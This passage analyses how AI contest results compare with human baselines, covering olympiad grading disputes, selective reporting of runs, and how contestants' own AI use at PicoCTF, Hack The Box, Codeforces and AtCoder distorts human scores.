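Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. After the contestants had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports RedNote's score as a fact, whereas NDTV attributes it to the company. NDTV also mentions the investor's four perfect scores but doesn't say who graded them. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that the graders were AI agents based on Claude and that one of the four models came from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

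The AI verifiers in Nvidia's system and a separate jury of AI models both valued the system's solutions at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave them 30. The entire difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the AI graders shared a blind spot, so adding more graders of the same kind would not have helped. The two-point error is small, but it is larger than the one-point margin by which Nvidia's system won gold.

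The system earned 28 points by solving the other four problems completely, so it reached the cutoff of 29 only because the official graders gave credit for incomplete work. AutoFyn's graders gave no points to a solution that left an essential step unproved. Under that rule, the same work would probably have earned 28 points and a silver medal.

### Which results get published

The IMO publishes every contestant's score, including the zeros. A company whose AI system does badly can usually keep the result private, so the announced AI results are a biased sample of all attempts.

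The bias can also arise within one company. If Nvidia had reported the best of its five later runs on the IOI problems instead of the average, its score would have been 24 points higher. Entering the competition live prevents a company from picking its best run, because there is only one, but the company can still choose not to announce a poor score.

The IOI's 2025 rules dealt mainly with the timing and wording of announcements. Companies needed the IOI's approval to announce results and had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, so that they would not distract from the students. The IMO had asked for something similar that summer. Willison reports that Google's Demis Hassabis said his company had waited, while Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its result first. The IOI's rules did not require companies to publish bad results.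 The IOI was also receiving what its treasurer called substantial sums from AI companies, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder final its system won. Such sponsorship is a reason to prefer organisers who publish every score, although it doesn't make a result false.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has better rules, at least as written. Its *AI Model Track* required companies to register their models before the 2026 contest and ranks the models separately from the students. The rules limit each company to three models and call for clear reporting of costs and caveats (IOAI, 2026). If the organisers publish every registered model's result, readers can see the failures too.

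### CAI's sixth place

A developer can also choose when to report a result. CAI was sixth in the 48-hour AI vs. Humans contest when its developers paused it after three hours, and it finished 20th or 21st. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list both ranks, but they base much of their case for CAI's "dominance" on its best rank in each of five contests, which put it ahead of 99% of teams on average.

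CAI's developers also paused it at hour 24 of a 48-hour contest on industrial control systems run by the security company Dragos. CAI was first after seven to eight hours and finished sixth. The pause doesn't fully explain the drop, because CAI had scored its last points shortly after hour 20. The developers write that it had run out of challenges it was likely to solve.

In a third contest, which lasted 64 days, CAI started on day 51 and reached 11,500 points in 60 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum of 16,000 with about two more days. The estimate assumes CAI would have kept solving challenges at a similar rate, but the 27% it left unsolved were probably harder than the rest.

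An entrant's best rank during a contest is never worse than its final rank, so comparing CAI's best rank with other teams' final results would always favour CAI. Ranking everyone after three hours is fairer but still imperfect, because teams with 48 hours may start with the hardest challenges or go to bed, and would have worked differently if they had known that only the first three hours counted. CAI's sixth place is therefore good evidence that it was fast, but only weakly supports calling it the sixth-best entrant.

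### Equal conditions or usual resources

Some people think AI and human results can be compared only if both took the test under equal conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in 2025, in a post quoted by The Sizzle, against simple comparisons between AI systems and IMO contestants when the AI teams choose their own test method. The attendee who objected to claims of official grading wanted an outside arbiter to set and publish the conditions. On this view, a system that writes 1,800 programs per problem on 760 chips is doing a different task from a student at one computer, and its score is little evidence of whether it reasons better.

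Others reply that people don't use AI systems under exam conditions. A company that needs a program by tonight can run hundreds of copies of a model, but it can't hire hundreds of programmers like Xu Qiwen. A test that forbids running many copies would exclude one of the main reasons to use AI. Ficek and colleagues take roughly this position when they describe their result as a comparison of whole systems under the same time and submission limits.

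The disagreement is partly about what the result is for. A live entry under contest rules shows whether a system can win that contest. A test with one attempt and no feedback is better for comparing models, because differences in the surrounding software affect the result less. Someone deciding whether to give a job to AI or to a person needs to know what each can do with its usual resources and how much each costs. None of these tests can show whether a model and a person are equally clever, because evaluators can't give a person a model's memory or limit a model to a person's single train of thought.

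Evaluators can avoid some of the dispute by publishing results at several levels of resources. On the 2025 IOI tasks, Nvidia's model averaged 304 points with one submission per problem, 344 with ten that it selected from 200 programs, and 502 with 50 submissions and feedback. Readers can use the first figure if they consider the last set of conditions unfair, or the last figure if they want to know what Nvidia can achieve.

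The argument for testing AI systems with their usual resources also applies to people. Professional programmers normally have the internet, colleagues and more than five hours, and contest standings don't measure how much better they would do with these. An evaluator who gives an AI system its usual resources but takes the human scores from an olympiad is therefore applying the argument only to the AI system.

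## Whether contestants' own use of AI spoils the baseline

Contestants increasingly use AI, with or without permission. Results meant to show human performance then include those of people working with AI, so an evaluator who ranks an AI system against them is partly comparing AI with AI.

Suppose an AI system beats 90% of people who work unaided but only 50% of those who use a similar system. It would beat 90% of the field if nobody used AI, 70% if half did, and 50% if everyone did. Its percentile would fall by 40 points even though neither the system nor people's unaided ability had changed. If every contestant pasted the tasks into that same system and submitted its answers, it would finish near the middle however capable it was.

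Contestants' use of AI tends to make the AI being judged look worse, unlike most of the biases in a large, easy, open contest. The median rises if ordinary entrants use AI, but hardly moves if only the strongest teams do, because they were already above it. AI can also bring so many teams to the maximum score that only speed separates them.

Better AI tools for contestants could shorten an AI system's measured time horizon even if the system had not changed, because the horizon is based on how long people take to solve a challenge. If unaided people need four hours for a challenge and assisted people need one, a system that solves half of such challenges has a four-hour horizon measured against unaided people and a one-hour horizon measured against assisted people.

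Converting results to ratings doesn't correct for contestants' use of AI. Elo ratings reflect only the gaps between contestants, so if AI improved everyone's performance equally, the ratings would stay the same and each would represent better performance than before. If only some contestants use AI, they gain rating points at the expense of the others. Problem difficulty ratings also fall, because contestants with a given rating can now solve harder problems. A rating of 2000 earned in 2026 may therefore represent a different level of performance from one earned in 2021.

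### Evidence from hacking contests

Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, for companies' security teams, is one of the few contests that count AI agents among their entrants. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) reports 93 designated agent accounts on 54 teams in 2026. Agents were most common near the top, on 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. This doesn't show that agents caused the strong results, as Hack The Box acknowledges, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The count leaves out anyone who used a chatbot and submitted the flag from an ordinary account, so more than 54 teams may have used AI.

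The median solve came about 26 hours into the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026, so about four fifths of the fall happened before 2026. The designated agents can't directly explain much of the fall, because they submitted only 4.2% of the flags in 2026. Even if all of those flags came early, removing them would only move the median to about the 52nd percentile of the current solve times. Undeclared AI use could explain more, but so could better preparation or familiarity with the platform, and Hack The Box says its data cannot isolate a single cause. It also describes the mix of difficulty as comparable across the three years in one place, but says elsewhere that the mix of challenges changed.

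The record of PicoCTF is longer and shows a sharper break. Kearns and colleagues compared the 2026 contest with earlier ones.

| Measure | Earlier contests | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,000–5,150 | 0 |
| Solve rate on hard challenges, whole field | 5–7% | Above 18% |
| Median time until the first team solved a hard challenge | 40–340 minutes | 5 minutes |
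| Active first-timers who solved a hard challenge | 20–26%, except in 2022 | Nearly half |

On this measure, an AI system that solved exactly one hard challenge would have outperformed at least 74% of active first-timers in each of 2021, 2023 and 2024, but only slightly more than half in 2026.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, but they did not observe which tools people used, so they consider three other explanations. They have good reason to reject leaked flags, because leaks usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 teams were faster from the opening minutes. They also say that the challenges were no easier than before, but that claim rests mostly on their own judgement of the designs.

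Kearns and colleagues' argument against a change in the entrants as the explanation is weaker. They reason that if 2026 had attracted more talented people, everyone would have done better, but returning players did not. Only 41% of those who returned after 2023 improved their percentile, down from 84% before AI tools were widely available. Percentiles are relative, though, so strong newcomers would lower them even for returning players who had learned as much as before. Kearns and colleagues also suspect that the later group was broader and less specialised, which would itself be a change in the entrants.

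A few highly automated teams could have produced the five-minute figure, since it covers only the fastest team on each challenge, but they could not have tripled the solve rate of the whole field. AI is probably the main reason for the break, though nobody can say how much of the break it explains.

The top of other contests may be changing in the same way. Writing for the security company OtterSec, Debono (2026) says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking at every tier of event. Easier challenges could also narrow the gap, but that explanation is less convincing if the gap is shrinking at every tier.

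### What Codeforces, AtCoder and Metaculus allow

A ban on AI shows what contestants were supposed to do. Codeforces adopted one in September 2024. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (MikeMirzayanov, 2024) lets contestants use AI to translate a problem but not to solve it during a rated round. The contests in CodeElo ran from May to November 2024, so its human baseline combines results from before and after the ban.

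Nobody outside Codeforces knows how many people break the rule. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) reported moving up from 3,141st to 3,017th in one round after the site removed other entrants, and concluded that more than 4% of the top 3,000 had cheated with AI. But a change in rank doesn't show why Codeforces removed anyone.

The removals would hardly affect an AI system's percentile. At least 15,569 people entered that round, and in a field that size the change would move a system in the same place from the top 20.2% to the top 19.5%. Undetected AI users could matter much more. Another Codeforces user, vn4k (2026), claims in *Enough Is Enough* that the site relies on its community to find cheaters and catches only a few of them.

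AtCoder has repeatedly tightened its rules on AI. In November 2024, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) described the effect of AI on ratings as "not significant at present", but imposed stricter limits because users were unhappy. It left out AtCoder's hardest series, the Grand Contests, for which AtCoder planned to set only problems that AI could not solve. *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* then extended the ban to a harder division of another series because AI could now solve many of the easier problems there. In October 2025, less than a year after the first change, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the ban to the Grand Contests as well.

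The heuristic contests were more permissive. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) restricted uses of AI in which people did little and computing power decided the outcome, but still let contestants get ideas and code from AI. The 804 people ALE-Agent beat in December 2025 competed under this rule. The win is therefore at least as impressive as it would have been against unaided people, but the standings don't show how well unaided people would have done.

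AtCoder's ban on automated improvement soon became hard to follow. According to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), some ordinary AI services had begun to test and improve their own code repeatedly after a single standard prompt, so contestants could break the ban without meaning to. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) therefore prohibited generative AI in the short contests from 29 August 2026, except for translation and approved code completion. An evaluator who combines short contests from before and after that date is mixing results from contestants who could use generative AI with results from contestants who mostly could not.

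Metaculus admits bots to the Metaculus Cup alongside people. It can separate bot accounts from human ones, but someone who asks a chatbot for a probability and enters it by hand would presumably count as a human forecaster. If many people do this, the Cup's human results are partly AI-assisted.

### The case against open scoreboards, and the replies

A player who won Australia's largest CTF several times argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that open online contests no longer measure human skill cleanly. Contestants have always used tools, but now a model can do all the reasoning and a person need only copy the flag. A team can assign an AI agent to every challenge, let the agents run for an hour and then work on whatever the agents haven't solved. The standings then reflect how well a team automates its work and how much it can spend, as well as what its members know.

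PicoCTF's record makes the point about automation hard to dispute, but the point about money is less certain. In a university contest described below, the best agent would have come second for less than $100 in model fees. Harder contests could cost far more, especially if a team runs many agents for two days.

The player also reports that several strong teams have stopped competing or now send fewer people. If so, the standings are losing some of the best unaided competitors as others gain AI help. Their absence makes an AI system rank higher, which works against the drop in rank that contestants' use of AI usually causes. An evaluator therefore can't correct an old percentile just by assuming that today's field is stronger.

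Defenders of CTFs point out that AI still can't solve everything in the hardest finals. The player accepts this, but replies that few people compete in those finals, and they qualify through easier rounds that agents can already do well in. This matters for baselines too, because even if organisers supervise a final closely, AI use in the qualifying rounds may have determined who reached it.

Others compare language models to chess engines, which have not ended competitive chess. The player replies that chess players may not use engines during a game. The comparison therefore supports contests without AI, or separate tracks. AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into a Human Only Division and a With AI Division, which would give evaluators two baselines on similar tasks. But organisers would have to enforce the human division's rules. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all generative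 AI, including the autocomplete that AtCoder still allows in its short heuristic contests.

Debono would rather change the scoring than ban AI. In an ordinary CTF, a team either solves a challenge or doesn't, so the scores can't separate teams once AI solves most of the challenges. He proposes challenges in which teams' solutions are scored against each other, and recently ran one in which teams built bots to compete in a shooting game. This could spread out the top teams' scores again, but they would still be the scores of people working with AI.

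Organisers can also require contestants to declare how they used AI. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at CSAW, a student cybersecurity event, that distinguishes work guided by a person, work by an autonomous agent and a mixture of the two. Teams submit their conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions, and they get no credit for a correct flag without the steps that led to it. This gives much better information about AI use than a count of agent accounts.

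The final ranking at CSAW is a poor baseline. In 2025, solved challenges made up only 30% of the score, with 50% for creativity and 20% for presentation. The weights also differed in each of the two previous years. An evaluator would need solve records broken down by type of AI use instead of the published rankings.

The player's pessimism seems justified for easy and moderately difficult online CTFs. It applies much less to a supervised olympiad, where contestants work on isolated networks.

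### The cost of an unaided baseline

An evaluator can keep AI-assisted results out of the baseline by using only results from before contestants had useful AI. AlphaCode, for example, was compared with Codeforces contestants from December 2021, when no public AI system could have helped many people much. PicoCTF's results from 2021 and 2022 would serve the same purpose for student hacking.

After that, the cutoff is harder to choose, because a date that is safe for one contest may be too late for another. At PicoCTF, the teams ranked 6th to 50th did no better on hard challenges in 2025 than in 2024, but they did better in 2026. In Hack The Box's contest, solve times fell most between 2024 and 2025. The player who declared the scene dead dates the first effects to GPT-4, released in March 2023, which could solve many moderately difficult challenges from a single prompt.

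Freezing the baseline also limits the evaluator to old tasks, whose solutions the AI system may have seen in training. New tasks avoid this, but the 2021 contestants didn't attempt them, so the evaluator has to judge their difficulty from new results or someone's estimate. The old results also can't show how much unaided people have improved since then. An evaluator who needs unaided results on new tasks could recruit a panel, at the usual expense.

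Supervised events solve both problems by having people today do new tasks without AI. The *Technical rules* of CTU Open, a university programming contest, let contestants use the network only to submit solutions, ask questions and print. Debono suggests contests in which participants share their screens while they work, which would cost less than bringing everyone to one place, though a shared screen doesn't reveal a second computer. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparisons between people to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where participants can see how others work.

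Contests held on site have a smaller and more selective field. Classrooms can bring in beginners and finals can bring in experts, but neither can easily match the thousands of entrants of mixed skill that made open contests attractive. An evaluator also has to check that an on-site contest banned AI, because some permit it.

Organisers can use timing checks to try to remove contestants who used AI while keeping the large online field. The organisers of the 2026 RITSEC CTF, a university contest that banned AI for solving challenges, wrote some tasks that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. They then looked at how quickly each team solved these tasks after starting. Teams had to submit flags immediately, so they couldn't explain a sudden run of solves by saying they had saved up flags.

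The organisers treated a fast time only as a reason to investigate. They asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions and looked for invented flags, which a person who had worked through the challenge would be unlikely to submit. They disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, mostly for invented flags. They received about 20 appeals and reversed one decision. Kearns and colleagues describe a related sign of AI use at PicoCTF, where some agents found false flags in online repositories and submitted them without their owners checking them.

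A check based on time alone would make too many mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of teams that use AI and 5% of those that don't. If 400 of 1,000 teams use AI, it flags 390, of which 360 used AI, and AI users make up about 7% of the teams left. If only 50 teams use AI, it flags about 93, and roughly half of those did not use it. The wrongly flagged teams are also the fastest unaided ones, so removing them makes people look slower than they are.

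The RITSEC organisers also concentrated on the top of the standings because they couldn't check everyone. This can leave many AI users in the middle of the field, where the median is. It can also remove much of the top. The organisers disqualified 28 of the 36 teams from the world's top 50 that entered. Even if every decision was right, the remaining results can't show how well those 28 teams would have done without AI.

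Timing checks will probably become less effective, because a contestant using AI who knows that organisers look at submission times can wait 25 minutes before submitting. Such delays would also make the recorded solve times inaccurate.

### People with AI as the baseline

If most people now do a job with AI, an evaluator may want to compare an AI system with those people instead of excluding them. AgentDS, the data-science contest that Luo and colleagues held in October 2025, allowed any AI tool. Its 29 teams therefore form a baseline for AI-assisted work, though the organisers did not control which tools each team used.

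Luo and colleagues afterwards ran AI systems without human help. The best of these, MorphMind, scored 0.510 out of 1 and came 9th, while the best team scored 0.860. In their reports, teams described choosing features from medical or business knowledge and rejecting complicated methods that AI had suggested. Some tried fully autonomous agents but abandoned them because they were expensive and needed extensive prompting.

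The conditions gave each side some advantages. MorphMind and the two other coding agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, whereas the teams had ten days. But the agents used Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that no team could have used in October 2025. Luo and colleagues had designed the challenges so that standard methods would do badly, which favoured people who knew the industry.

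Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI working together do better than either alone. The best assisted teams beat every AI system, which supports the comparison with AI alone. But the contest had no group of people working without AI, so it didn't test whether assisted teams do better than people alone.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* examines how people work with AI assistance at a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 players, 41 volunteered to use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with three Claude models that the assistant also offered.

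The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place. Most human teams did worse, even though many of their members could use the same models. The researchers blame poor prompting and missing context for many of the failures. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but once it began they most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked for a solution. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested. In these cases the person did little more than pass messages between the model and the computer, so the resulting score is close to an AI result.

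Skill with AI made a large difference. Among participants who knew little about hacking contests, about 64% of those with AI experience achieved middling or high scores, while 85% of those without it solved at most one challenge. The groups were small, and participants rated their own expertise. Still, a baseline from AI-assisted contestants probably depends on both how well they use AI and which model they have, so evaluators should record both.

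The developers of the best agent later retried the five challenges it had failed, with a person giving occasional guidance. They solved two more, which raised the total to 5,700 points and would have won the contest. This suggests that a skilled person can still improve a good agent's results. But this was a second attempt at those challenges, and the study used 2025 models, which are now old. A current agent might not have needed the help.

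To measure what AI adds to people's work and what people add to AI's, an evaluator needs three groups on the same tasks: people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Suppose they score 40, 60 and 70. AI alone beats people alone by 20 points, but an employer who removed the people from the combined group would lose ten points. AgentDS had no group of people working without AI, and NeuroGrid had no AI-only group.

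An assisted baseline also goes out of date whenever the tools improve. AtCoder is considering a partial remedy, in which contestants could use only an official AI service with a fixed credit limit. Everyone would have the same model and budget, and an evaluator could state exactly what help the human contestants had. AtCoder would have to replace the model eventually, and results from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.
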